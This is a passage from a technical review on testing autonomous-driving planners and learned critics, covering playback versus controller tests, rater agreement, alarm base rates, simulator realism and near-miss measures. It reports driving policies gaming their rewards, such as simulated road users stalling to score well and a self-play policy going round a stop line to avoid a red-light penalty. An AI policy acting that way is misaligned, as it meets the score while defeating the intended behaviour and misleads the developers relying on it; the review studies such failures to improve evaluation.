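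Two further tests help narrow down the cause of the collapse. When the optimised Qwen-Drive made one plan and kept to it for the whole run, switching from the controller to playback changed its score by only 0.005. Following a single plan exactly is therefore not enough to cause the collapse, which suggests that repeated replanning is responsible. In the other test, replacing recorded images with generated ones at the starting positions lowered the scores of both versions by similar amounts, 0.079 and 0.071. Imperfect images therefore seem an unlikely cause, although images from positions the car reached later could still have affected the two versions differently.

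The scenes are also unusual, because they came from another planner's failures, and each run is short. Reactive traffic does not seem to change the results much. In the earlier playback runs with reactive traffic, the two ReCogDrive models and Qwen-Drive still got worse, while NoRD and TOAD still improved.

### Is playback a fair test?

A real car uses a controller to follow its plan, and its tyres limit how fast it can accelerate or turn. Playback ignores both and moves the car directly to each planned position. It also calculates the car's speed from the spacing of the planned points, so an uneven plan gives the planner an implausible speed as input. Zhu and colleagues accept that the benchmark is not at fault when a controller makes a planner work well. The results with the controller are the better guide to how a planner would perform in a real car.

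The playback results still matter, though, because playback is not always the harsher test. The imitation versions of ReCogDrive, Qwen-Drive and NoRD all scored higher with playback than with the controller. The controller in this test is also the one NAVSIM uses for scoring, so ReCogDrive was tested with the same controller that was used to compute its reward. A real car would have a different controller, with delays and a different response to sudden requests. If that controller followed plans more closely, the results would be closer to playback, and nobody has yet shown how much of the gain would remain. Testing with several realistic controllers would show this better than using either playback or NAVSIM's controller.

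### Why NoRD and TOAD kept their gains

NoRD, a planner from the vehicle software company Applied Intuition (Rawal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), joins half-second pieces of movement to build each plan. It picks them from a fixed set of 2,048, obtained by clustering recorded human driving. The policy can combine the pieces badly, but the movement within each piece is always one that human drivers make. This may have kept reinforcement learning from producing the jagged plans seen in ReCogDrive.

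NoRD also started from a much worse position. Before reinforcement learning, 18.3% of its plans failed the collision or road gate, and afterwards 7.7% did. This drop accounts for almost all of its improvement in reported progress, because PDMS counts a failing plan's progress as zero. Progress among the plans that passed was unchanged, and its plans as a whole became slightly shorter and slower. A planner that fails this often can raise its score by driving better, while one that rarely fails can only make smaller gains in other ways.

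A third difference is the training algorithm. Rawal and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO raised NoRD's PDMS only from 0.767 to 0.772, while a variant that doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation raised it to 0.856. The division gave too little weight to scenes in which some plans passed and others crashed, and the weak policy had most to learn from those scenes.

TOAD, the method in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026), has explicit protections. Each round of its search centres on the eight best trajectories from the last. It varies accelerations and turning rates rather than positions, so every candidate is a smooth motion that a car could follow. It penalises candidates for straying from the original plan and for discomfort, which it calculates with a formula. At the end, TOAD keeps the original plan unless the new one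 scores higher.

These limits affect what the car does. After ten rounds of search on hard scenes, the trajectory TOAD followed had a direction compliance of 0.931, compared with 0.906 for the candidate with the highest predicted score. On the two-stage EPDMS benchmark, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues found that the search raised the score of the planner it was built for from 0.546 to 0.563, and that of a weaker planner, iPad, from 0.347 to 0.498. iPad's gain came mostly from fewer collisions and road departures, though it made somewhat less progress.

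The vocabulary and the penalties are reasonable explanations, but they are still guesses because Zhu and colleagues did not train or run the same planner with and without each constraint.

### Other cases in driving

Planners can also get worse at rare emergencies while their scores improve. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) edits pedestrians and stationary cars into real camera images, directly in the car's path. It measures how much the share of safe plans rises when the planner sees the edited images instead of the originals. For a car two seconds ahead, at speeds below 20 km/h, ReCogDrive's gain fell from 4.9 percentage points after imitation learning to 3.3 after reinforcement learning on PDMS, while its PDMS rose from 0.865 to 0.908. The gain for SimWAM, a planner built on a video generation model, fell from 6.1 to 4.1 points.

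Reinforcement learning is probably not the main cause. ReCogDrive's reaction to the car had already fallen from 10.4 to 4.9 points during the earlier switch to imitation learning, so any training on ordinary driving may weaken it. Still, PDMS did little to correct this. When Theodoridis and colleagues sampled groups of 32 plans for 300 edited training scenes, GRPO would have learned something from 26.3% of the groups, but would have reinforced a safe plan in only 1.3%. One reason may be that PDMS scores the motion after the controller has acted, while the researchers' safety check uses the plan itself.

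ReCogDrive's imitation version was then trained on examples of braking for inserted objects. Being able to see an obstacle improved its driving by an average of 0.5 points across all the tests before this training, and by 41.4 points after it. Its PDMS fell from 0.862 to 0.860, so a team choosing between the two versions by PDMS alone would have picked the original, which drives into pedestrians.

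A different problem arises when one part of the reward is easier to earn than the rest. In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained the planner AutoDrive-P³ with a PDMS reward dominated by progress. The policy first learned to drive further. Collisions and road departures increased, and PDMS fell well below its value before reinforcement learning. This is not reward hacking in the usual sense, because the score fell and a developer watching PDMS would have noticed.

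Their remedy is to let the planner rush for progress early in training, then switch to a reward for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and finishing near the human driver's position. The planner reached a final PDMS of 0.918 in half the training time, compared with 0.902 for its original training. It still traded some safety for progress, as its progress score rose by 5.2 points out of 100 while its scores for collisions, road departures and time to collision each fell by 0.3 to 1.1 points.

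Optimising for a reward can also distort simulated traffic. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early model for steering simulated road users scored well on its speed reward by making 76% of them stall. The researchers discovered this by checking how fast the road users were moving, since the reward alone looked good. The self-play policy that Sisask and colleagues trained on a map of Tartu avoided a red-light penalty by going round the stop line. It is perhaps the clearest driving example of a policy satisfying its reward as written but not as intended.

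### Repairing the Rater Feedback Score

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) also has loopholes, and Lu and colleagues closed two of them before using it to train DIAL. They checked each plan at every second from 1 to 5, instead of only at 3 and 5 seconds, and replaced the highest score from any rated trajectory with a weighted sum.

The weighted sum works as follows. If the rated trajectories have ratings y₁, y₂ and y₃, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ measure how closely the plan matches each of them on a scale from 0 to 1, the score at one moment is

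w₁y₁m₁ + w₂y₂m₂ + w₃y₃m₃, where wᵢ = e^(τyᵢ) / (e^(τy₁) + e^(τy₂) + e^(τy₃))

The constant τ sets how much more weight the best-rated trajectory gets than the others. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the policy cannot change them by moving closer to one trajectory.

Suppose the three trajectories are far apart and rated 10, 6 and 4. Under the standard formula, a plan that exactly matches one of them scores that trajectory's rating. With τ = 0.3, the weights are 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, and the same plans score 6.8, 1.2 and 0.5. Matching the trajectory rated 6 then scores 18% as much as matching the best one, down from 60%.

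Lu and colleagues trained with several versions of the reward and tested all of them with the standard RFS on 100 held-out sequences:

| Reward used in training | Best held-out RFS |
|---|---|
| Standard formula | 7.990 |
| More time points only | 7.965 |
| Weighted sum only, τ = 1 | 8.147 |
| Both changes, τ = 1 | 8.130 |
| Both changes, τ = 0.3 | 8.211 |
| More time points and equal weights | 7.834 |

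The weighted sum seems to have produced the improvement. Adding time points made no clear difference, but the test was unlikely to show one because the standard RFS doesn't score the motion between 3 and 5 seconds. A test of whether the extra points help would need to measure that motion. The differences are also small for a test on 100 sequences, and the same sequences were used to choose τ.

It is also unclear whether the policy trained on the standard formula was exploiting it. If so, that policy should have done unusually well on its training scenes and badly elsewhere, but the repaired reward gave better results on the training scenes too. The repaired reward may have helped mainly by widening the gap in reward between good and mediocre plans.

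A run that sampled plans from only one predicted intent per scene showed a clearer warning sign. Its RFS on the 338 training sequences kept rising, to 8.156, while its held-out score fell. Lu and colleagues call this reward hacking, though it could equally be ordinary overfitting, in which the policy memorises what raters liked in the training scenes.

### What carries over to learned critics

Nearly all of this evidence concerns scores computed by rules, and a learned critic that copies those rules has the same gaps. DriveReward, for example, takes five of its seven sub-scores from NAVSIM and has none for driving direction, so a policy trained on it has little incentive to avoid the wrong side of the road except where the legality score catches it. Similarly, if the training labels describe motion already smoothed by the tracking controller, a scoring head learns to give jagged plans high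 scores. A VLM that judges a drawing of the planned trajectory could detect the jaggedness if its visual perception is accurate enough.

Learned critics make errors that rules do not. The best evidence of this in driving comes from TOAD, because it searches for trajectories that a learned scorer rates highly. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues found that scorers trained on a fixed vocabulary of trajectories ranked those trajectories well but were inaccurate on others. Searching with these scorers produced worse driving than not searching. TOAD works with a scorer trained on freely generated trajectories, and even then its search stays close to the planner's proposal.

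Experiments with robots suggest that the usual accuracy test gives little warning of this. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) trained scorers on preferences between robot movements, then had a planner search for movements with high scores. In a task with a drawer, one scorer was right on 88% of held-out comparisons, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward on the movements the planner proposed. Searching harder made the results worse. In another task, a scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

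Checking whether the robot completes its task may not be enough either. In *CriticHack* (2026), policies trained on a learned visual reward succeeded more often, but one kind of failure also became more common. A driving policy could likewise reach its destination more often while cutting more corners. To catch this, a developer would have to count corner-cutting separately, on drives from the optimised policy, using a measure that was not used in the reward.

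## Checking a critic against human judgement

Developers want a critic to score driving as a sensible person would. The most direct test is to have people judge the same drives and count how often the critic agrees with them. The result depends on who the judges are, what they are shown and asked, how the researchers handle disagreement among the judges, and which statistic the researchers report.

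People's judgements of the same driving event can differ depending on the question they are asked. In a small study, *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) ran a simple automatic emergency braking system on drone recordings of real traffic. Three people with a background in automotive engineering then watched top-down replays of each moment when the system would have braked. On a five-point scale, they rated whether a driver would want the car to brake, whether the situation was critical, whether a collision would have followed without braking, and whether braking was correct overall. For example, a driver may want the car to brake for a cyclist who passes very close, even if the car would not have hit the cyclist without braking.

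Finally, the three raters saw a rule-based program's verdict and rated whether they agreed with it. The program had approved the braking in 36 of the 204 events. The raters agreed with 41.7% of these approvals if only the least favourable of the three ratings counts for each event. Agreement rises to 94.5% with the middle rating and 100% with the most favourable.

### Pairs, verdicts and ratings

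In a pairwise test, people choose the better of two drives. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, a study from the driverless-car developer Motional, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed annotators pairs of simulated drives through the same traffic and asked which drive was more reasonable. Annotators don't have to decide what a numerical score means, but the drive they choose can still be terrible. In one pair, one drive hits a pedestrian and the other hits a vehicle.

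A yes-or-no verdict shows whether a drive is acceptable, which a developer needs to know when searching logs for bad driving. Sun and colleagues used this format for DriveJudge. But two people who would rank ten drives in the same order may disagree about which ones are acceptable. The format also puts a slightly late brake and a near miss in the same category.

Numerical ratings, which Waymo's Rater Feedback Score uses, keep these differences of degree, but people use scales differently. In the braking study, one person gave a neutral or "somewhat" answer in 32 cases, while the other two did so in 3 and 11. Correlation, the usual statistic for ratings, can miss such differences. *Bench4Merge* (2024) compared scores from human experts with those from a language model, DeepSeek-R1, on 100 simulated motorway merges. The correlation was above 0.8, although the scores differed by up to one or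 two points. A critic that scored every drive two points higher than people did would correlate perfectly with them, but with a fixed pass mark it would pass many drives that they would fail.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can look impressive when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two people each call 85% of drives reasonable and 15% failures. If both answered at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of drives. Researchers therefore often report

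(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two common versions are *Cohen's kappa* and *Krippendorff's alpha*, which estimate chance agreement in slightly different ways. If the two people agree on 90% of drives, the result is 0.61. If half the drives were failures, the same 90% would give 0.80. If only 5% were, it would give −0.05.

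In the braking study, all three people gave the same overall verdict on 73.0% of events, with an alpha of 0.70. When asked whether they agreed with the program, they gave identical answers on 76.0% of events, but alpha was only 0.12. Nearly all the answers were "strongly agree", so chance alone would have produced most of the matches. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more extreme case from outside driving, with 95.57% agreement and an alpha of 0.101. A low alpha on such lopsided answers means that the sample contains too few cases of the rarer answer to show whether the raters can recognise it, so it isn't evidence that they were careless. Readers need the raw agreement, the chance-corrected figure and the share of each answer.

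### How far people agree about driving

Helou and colleagues collected 40,560 choices on 1,682 pairs of drives, or about 24 per pair. The 65 annotators said they had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, and they had to pass a test on easy pairs. Helou and colleagues combined all the choices into one reference answer for each pair. They then trained several models to predict it from how badly each drive broke 14 rules. These are the results for the most accurate kind of model in their detailed comparison, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees:

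| Annotators who chose the more popular drive | Pairs | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 60.9% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 65.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 75.7% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 82.7% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 93.3% |

The model's overall accuracy was 82.3%, slightly below that of the median annotator, who matched the reference answers 84.1% of the time. A rough calculation from the table suggests that even a critic that always picked the more popular drive would agree with a randomly chosen annotator on only about 83% of pairs. When the labels come from one person, a critic can exceed this rate only by learning that person's tastes.

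Accuracy on pairs where people nearly all agree is more informative, but it still counts all mistakes equally. In the pair with the two collisions, the random forest ranked the drive that hit the pedestrian higher, while 29 of 34 annotators preferred the drive that hit the vehicle. A hand-written list of the same rules in order of priority was slightly less accurate, at 78.9% of the pairs it could decide, but it can never make that mistake because avoiding pedestrians comes first. A developer should therefore check the most serious errors separately.

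Trained assessors can agree closely. *Validation of Brief Screening Tools to Identify Impaired Driving Among Older Adults* describes a 50-minute road test in which an occupational therapist rates the driver's safety from 1 to 10. Agreement between raters was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. *Standardized on-road tests assessing fitness-to-drive in people with cognitive impairments* gives correlations between raters for another road test of 0.84 on a closed course and 0.74 on open roads. But each score covers a whole drive, so disagreements about single manoeuvres can cancel out. These figures therefore don't show that assessors would agree about four seconds of driving.

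Agreement seems to be lower when trained raters judge shorter episodes from video. In *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, three trained raters scored how well drivers took back control from an automated car, and their average kappa was 0.67. Their scores differed by more than three points in 6 of 66 cases. The raters discussed these cases, and the researchers then averaged the three scores for every case.

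Discussion between labellers can catch mistakes, but their disagreements are also useful because they show how well a critic could possibly do. Researchers can't measure this disagreement if only one person labels each item. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) checked an automatic judge of written driving reasoning on 200 outputs, which two people divided between them. On one measure, the judge gave the same answer as the human in 92.0% of cases. No output had two human labels, so it is unknown whether two people would have agreed more or less often.

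### DriveCritic: one person's preferences

The same problem affects DriveCritic, the model that chooses between two trajectories. The paper's main author, who has more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving, labelled all 1,166 test pairs, refining a written guideline along the way and then checking every label against it. This makes the labels consistent with one another, but not necessarily with what other drivers would choose. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between raters. They also discarded pairs too ambiguous to judge, so the accuracy figure covers only cases that seemed clear to the annotator.

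An annotator who sometimes departs from the common view could make a critic's score too low or too high. Suppose the annotator departs from it in 10% of pairs, independently of the critic's mistakes. A critic that matches the common view in 82.5% of pairs would then score 76.0%, which is what DriveCritic scored. But a critic that had learned the annotator's habits would score higher than its rate of agreement with the common view.

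The training labels are less reliable because no person assigned them. In 8% of the test set's lane-keeping pairs, the annotator contradicted the assumption that the human drive is better, and in 18% of its progress pairs, the annotator disagreed with GPT-5. If the training set has the same rates of disagreement, about one in eight training labels differs from what the annotator would have chosen.

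The annotator preferred the human drive in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, so always picking the human drive would beat DriveCritic by 2.2 percentage points. That gap could be chance, since a test of this size has an uncertainty of about 2.5 points either way. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because DriveCritic's input doesn't label which drive is the human one.

However, DriveCritic may have learned to recognise the human drive. That drive was the "right" answer in every lane-keeping pair used for training, so recognising it was enough to get them all right. In the progress pairs, the human drive is always the slower one, and DriveCritic receives both progress scores, so it could use them to tell which is which. Correcting for chance doesn't reveal the problem, because the labels A and B are assigned at random and each is right about half the time. Always picking the human drive gets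 a corrected score of 0.56, compared with 0.52 for DriveCritic.

A better test would measure accuracy separately on the 254 pairs in which the annotator preferred the other trajectory to the human drive. A critic that always picked the human drive would get all of these wrong. Song and colleagues report only one accuracy for all pairs, so we can't tell from their results how much DriveCritic relies on context and how much on recognising human driving.

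### Two accounts of the same labels

Sun and colleagues, who reused the DriveCritic pairs to test DriveJudge, write that GPT-4 annotated the pairs and humans verified them. Song and colleagues describe the labels differently, and their account is probably correct because they made the dataset. The discrepancy is odd, since two researchers worked on both papers.

Who proposed the labels matters because people may go along with an answer they have already seen. In the braking study, people's average distance from the program's verdict fell from 0.31 to 0.24 points after they saw it. They also saw the data behind the verdict, so some may have changed their minds for good reasons.

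The results for EPDMS also suggest that the 304 pairs Sun and colleagues dropped were the progress pairs in which the annotator preferred the slower human drive. EPDMS was right on about 483 of the original pairs and about 487 of the 862 remaining ones, so it must have been wrong on nearly all of the dropped ones. Pairs of this kind would produce those errors, because EPDMS always favours the faster trajectory when the other sub-scores are perfect. Its accuracy rose from 41.4% to 56.5% only because the test had changed.

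The comparison with other methods also seems to mix the two versions of the test. Sun and colleagues give accuracies of 55.2% for GPT-5 and 64.8% for the image classifier, which are identical to those Song and colleagues measured on all 1,166 pairs. Sun and colleagues probably took these figures from the earlier paper, in which case they don't show how those methods would do on the 862 pairs.

### DriveJudge: clips chosen by the rules

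The 33,577 windows in the DriveJudge dataset come from 10,732 labelled segments of driving, about three per segment, so the dataset contains fewer independent judgements than windows. Annotators gave a short reason for each verdict, but Sun and colleagues don't report how many people judged each segment or how often the annotators agreed.

The test uses only segments in which the human driver scored badly on the rules. This is a good way to find cases where the rules conflict with human judgement, but it leaves out the ordinary good driving that EPDMS correctly scores highly. EPDMS's AUC of 57.7 therefore probably understates how well it separates good driving from bad in general.

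The selection also leaves out bad driving that the rules scored highly. DriveJudge uses the same kind of rules, so the test cannot measure how often it would miss such driving. Because every clip shows a human driver, the test doesn't cover mistakes typical of trained policies, such as the zigzagging plans that appeared after reinforcement learning.

### When bad driving is rare

Failures are far rarer in ordinary driving than in the DriveJudge dataset, and this changes what an alarm from a critic means.

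Suppose a critic flags 90% of bad drives and 5% of good ones, and that one drive in 1,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 drives, 100 are bad and the critic flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms are right, or 1.8%. In general, if p is the share of bad drives, r the share of those that the critic catches, and f the share of good drives that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are right is

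pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The same critic looks very different depending on the mix of drives:

| Share of drives that are bad | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 23.3% (DriveJudge's test set) | 84.5% |
| 15.3% (DriveJudge's full dataset) | 76.5% |
| 1% | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |

When one drive in 1,000 is bad, the critic would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.09% of good drives for at least half its alarms to be right. Accuracy doesn't help in spotting this problem, because a critic that approved every drive would be correct on 99.9% of them, compared with 95% for this critic.

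Sun and colleagues also report average precision, which summarises the share of the critic's alarms that are correct as its threshold varies. For failures, DriveJudge reached 59.0, compared with 23.3 for guessing. Unlike AUC, average precision depends on how common failures are, so it would be lower on ordinary driving logs, where failures are rarer, even if DriveJudge worked equally well.

A critic whose alarms are mostly false can still save a lot of work. In the example, reviewers would find 90 of the 100 bad drives by watching 5,085 drives instead of 100,000. Measuring what the critic misses is harder. The 94,915 drives it passes include 10 bad ones, and a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them. A developer could instead add known failures to the logs and count how many the critic catches, but this tests only the kinds of failure somebody thought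 to add.

### Passengers and experts

Engineers or researchers often label the test sets, and their judgements may differ from those of passengers. *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023) notes that passengers may perceive more risk than drivers do, because they cannot intervene and may not understand what the car is about to do. An engineer who knows that the car has detected a cyclist may approve of a pass that frightens someone in the back seat.

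Passengers may also fail to notice things that engineers measure. In a simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), people experienced different driving styles and then tried to identify them. They recognised the sporty style 79.9% of the time, but the style that always kept to the centre of the lane only 34.4% of the time. EPDMS deducts points for straying from the centre, so it may partly measure something passengers barely perceive. The rule may still be useful, because a car's position in its lane also affects other road users.

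Experts and other people can broadly agree on a ranking but still differ on individual cases. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), a study of computer-generated pictures, compared ratings by AI researchers with those by college students. Correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.88, but kappa was as low as 0.34 for some qualities. If driving is similar, a critic that matches expert labels may rank planners much as passengers would, but often disagree with passengers about individual manoeuvres.

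### What a short clip leaves out

Some qualities of driving, such as comfort, are hard to judge by eye because a viewer doesn't feel the braking. Helou and colleagues found that annotators had difficulty judging comfort and speed from a simulation, and Song and colleagues left one of the comfort scores out of their analysis partly for this reason.

People can misjudge whether a collision happened. The images in *The Reasonable Crowd* did not always show whether two road users had touched, which may explain why five of the 34 annotators chose the drive that hit the pedestrian. In the braking study, software found 38 events in which the recorded boxes of two road users overlapped. The three viewers were told to report such overlaps, but all three missed one, and in three other events at least one viewer mistook a close pass for an overlap. When accurate positions are available, a program should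 check for contact.

A clip may also not show why the car acted. Betschinske and Peters give the example of a car that brakes for an object that isn't there. A viewer may approve of the braking if the scene looks dangerous for some other reason. To catch the error, the viewer would need a record of the car's detections.

A single rating also gives little information about how long a danger lasted. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had 2,164 people watch six-second clips of motorway driving and rate the most dangerous moment in each from 0 to 10. A brief scare and six seconds of following too closely can get the same rating, so the researchers estimated how the perceived risk rose and fell, using response patterns from people who had rated risk continuously in a driving simulator. On nine simulator events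 held out for testing, the estimates differed from the continuous ratings by an average of 0.29 points. All nine involved the same kind of merge, so the method may work less well in other situations.

Longer clips and additional data can help. For *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset of driving styles, an auditor checked 240 labels by watching 60-second clips alongside graphs of the car's signals. The auditor agreed with 93.0% of the labels, excluding 12 uncertain cases. Agreement was 100% for slowing down before a curve but 84% for keeping a large gap to the car ahead, which is more a matter of opinion. The auditor saw each label before judging it, so this agreement shows that the labels are defensible but not that another person would have chosen them independently.

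Even a long recording doesn't show what would have happened if the car had acted differently, so viewers have to guess whether, for example, braking half a second later would have caused a crash. When the three people in the braking study judged whether a collision would have followed without braking, their agreement was only about 0.65 (alpha).

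## Checking a critic against simulation and the road

Simulators and fleets of real cars can both test a critic without relying on anyone's opinion. A simulator can rerun a scene to find out whether braking later would have led to a crash, and a fleet eventually has crashes of its own. But less data is available for tests that come closer to real crashes.

### From one plan to a whole drive

The check that needs the fewest resources compares the same planners' open-loop scores, which rate single plans, with their closed-loop scores, which rate simulated drives. If the two agree, developers can often use the faster open-loop test instead of the closed-loop one. Most of the evidence concerns PDMS and EPDMS, but it is also relevant to learned critics that copy those scores.

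*NAVSIM* was the first to compare PDMS with closed-loop results, using runs in nuPlan. PDMS agreed with those results better than nuPlan's older open-loop score did. The agreement was closer when the runs lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, presumably because a four-second plan contains little information about what happens later.

Cao and colleagues repeated the test with 83 planners. They left traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort out of EPDMS, which nuPlan does not score in closed loop. The single-stage score correlated at 0.83 with the closed-loop score. Adding the second stage, which starts the planner from positions it might have drifted to, raised the correlation to 0.89. The two-stage test needed about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for a closed-loop run.

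These figures probably overstate how well EPDMS distinguishes between good planners. Some of the 83 planners just continued the car's current motion, and almost any sensible score would separate those from a competent planner. All 83 received exact positions and maps, so the test did not cover planning from camera images. nuPlan's closed-loop score also penalises many of the same faults as EPDMS, which accounts for some of the agreement.

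Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, made a harder comparison, between NAVSIM's real images and Bench2Drive's simulated routes. From published results, they found eight planners with complete scores on both. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of planners and d is the difference between a planner's two ranks. Identical rankings give ρ = 1. For PDMS the squared differences add up to 8, so ρ is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. For displacement error, ρ was −0.36 across seven planners. A negative correlation is expected, since lower error should go with better driving, but one this weak could easily be due to chance.

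The 0.90 is also uncertain because it is based on only eight planners. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.55 to 0.98. PDMS ordered three of the 28 possible pairs wrongly. All three pairs were among the five planners with the highest PDMS, where a developer most needs the ranking to be right.

Of the sub-scores, progress had the highest correlation with the closed-loop score (0.83) and collisions the lowest (0.45). Collision scores varied little, with seven of the eight planners between 97.8 and 98.6, so the lower correlation doesn't show that avoiding crashes matters less than progress.

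The planner SafeDrive came third on PDMS, with the best scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame timid driving, which they say loses points in closed loop, but their own data do not support this well. Two planners that made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM beat it on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues also used a version of the closed-loop score that does not deduct points for slow driving, which is reported separately.

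### The same planner, trained in different ways

Planners differ in size, sensors and training data, so it is hard to tell why one performs better than another. *World Engine* (2026) avoids this problem by giving one planner several kinds of further training. Its closed-loop tests use 288 rare, difficult scenes. Zhu and colleagues found that gains on these same scenes can reverse when the execution interface changes.

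| Further training | Open-loop PDMS, rare scenes | Closed-loop PDMS | Scenes without a crash or road departure | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 61.0 | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Recordings of common scenes | 49.4 | 60.2 | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 59.2 | 62.8 | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 62.7 | 63.2 | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Simulated drives in rare scenes | 61.9 | 67.3 | 78.0% | 56.7 |
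| Simulated drives with varied traffic | 59.8 | 70.1 | 88.9% | 47.7 |

Training on recordings of rare scenes raised the open-loop score by 12.1 points, and training on simulated drives with varied traffic raised it by 12.7. The closed-loop gains were 1.8 and 9.1 points, respectively. The open-loop score therefore reflected both improvements but little of the difference between them. The open-loop score was highest for the planner trained on synthetic replays, which avoided most failures but made the least progress.

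Simulated drives, unlike recordings, can train the planner to recover from its own errors. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance model openpilot, similarly found that without examples of correcting its own sideways drift, the policy did little better than it did after training on recordings. The comparison in *World Engine* somewhat favours the paper's own method, because the planner was trained and tested in the same simulator, though on different scenes.

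The problem occurs in more than one simulator. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a test on 28 kinds of traffic event in which gains in open-loop score did not reliably carry over to closed-loop driving. The best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a rule-based planner.

### Does the simulator match the road?

A closed-loop score can mislead if the simulator is unrealistic. One way to check is to change a single part of the simulation. Cao and colleagues took a planner trained only on real images and gave it generated images of the same scenes from the same positions. Its recognition of roads and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6 on a 100-point scale, but its EPDMS fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. Flaws in the images seem to matter little near the recorded path. They may matter more farther from it, where a policy that drives badly will often end up, since *World Engine*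 reports that its images get worse as the car leaves the path.

A paired test checks the whole simulator at once. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes the version used by Waabi, the self-driving truck company she founded:

1. A truck drives on a real road with a particular software release.
2. Waabi rebuilds the scene in its simulator, including the other road users, weather and lighting.
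3. The same software drives through the rebuilt scene in closed loop, usually for tens of seconds.
4. A program compares the two paths and computes

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi's simulator scored 99.7%, which means that the simulated truck ended up, on average, very close to where the real one did. The score is not the percentage of crashes the simulator predicts.

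Urtasun does not say what the distance is relative to. If it is the length of the drive, 0.3% is 1.5 m for a truck travelling at 25 m/s for 20 seconds. An error of 1.5 m along the road is usually harmless, but the same error sideways could put the truck over a lane marking. The average can also stay high despite a rare failure. If 999 scenarios scored 99.8% and one scored zero because the truck braked hard on the road but not in the simulator, the average would still be 99.7%. The five published examples are lane changes and merges, so they do not show how well the simulator reproduces an emergency.

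Paired tests are still better than comparing overall statistics, as Urtasun argues. A system might brake hard for imaginary pedestrians in simulation and for scraps of tyre on a real motorway. The hard-braking totals could match even though the two problems are different and the simulator had not reproduced the real one.

Developers could test a critic on the same pairs by having it score both drives. If the two paths match but the critic gives one drive 0.9 and the other 0.4, it is probably reacting to something artificial in the simulation. This test needs no human labels, but a critic that makes the same mistake on both drives would pass it.

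Waabi's *Mixed Reality Testing Pushes the Boundaries of AV Safety* also combines real and simulated driving. A real truck drives on a test track while an onboard simulator adds virtual traffic. The truck's brakes, tyres and delays are real, and hitting a virtual car injures nobody, but the other traffic's behaviour still comes from a model.

A smaller experiment compared simulation with a real car. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested versions of the planner ReCogDrive in a full-size vehicle without further real-world training. The original version completed one of five trials without the safety driver braking to avoid a collision. The version given further open-loop training completed four of five. This improvement agreed with the simulation results. However, if the training had made no difference, a result at least this favourable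 would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) cites United Nations guidelines, the New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving, that combine simulation with track tests, road tests and audits. But companies do not share one measure of realism. Tech Brew (2025) reported Urtasun's complaint that everyone uses simulators but there is no universal framework for assessing them.

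### Near misses

A fleet has many near misses for every crash, so a critic that could predict near misses would be much easier to test. Two common measures are hard braking and time to collision. For a car following another, the second is

time to collision = gap / (own speed − speed of the car ahead)

A car 30 m behind another and 5 m/s faster will hit it in 6 seconds if neither changes speed. If both travel at 25 m/s with 5 m between them, the gap is not closing, so the time-to-collision formula gives no collision, even though the second car will probably hit the first if the first brakes hard.

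Hard braking is also ambiguous. It can mean that the car noticed a danger late, that another driver cut in, or that the car braked for something that wasn't there. A policy that never brakes hard, even to avoid a collision, would look perfect on this measure until it crashed.

Near misses and crashes can also change by different amounts, because

crashes = near misses × the share of near misses that end in a crash

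and training can affect both factors. *World Engine* includes an example from Huawei's production driving system, tested in simulation. In 643 rare scenarios where another car cuts in, further training reduced collisions by 45.5% but reduced time-to-collision events by only 13.4%. Anyone estimating the improvement from near misses would have found less than a third of it. With a policy that keeps larger gaps but reacts later, near misses could instead overstate the improvement.

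These were simulated collisions, and Wang and colleagues' correlation of 0.59 was between time to collision and a simulated driving score. Neither result shows that near misses on real roads predict crashes there. A proper test would check whether a fleet's near misses in one period predict its crashes in the next, on the same roads and with similar traffic.

### A model of a careful driver

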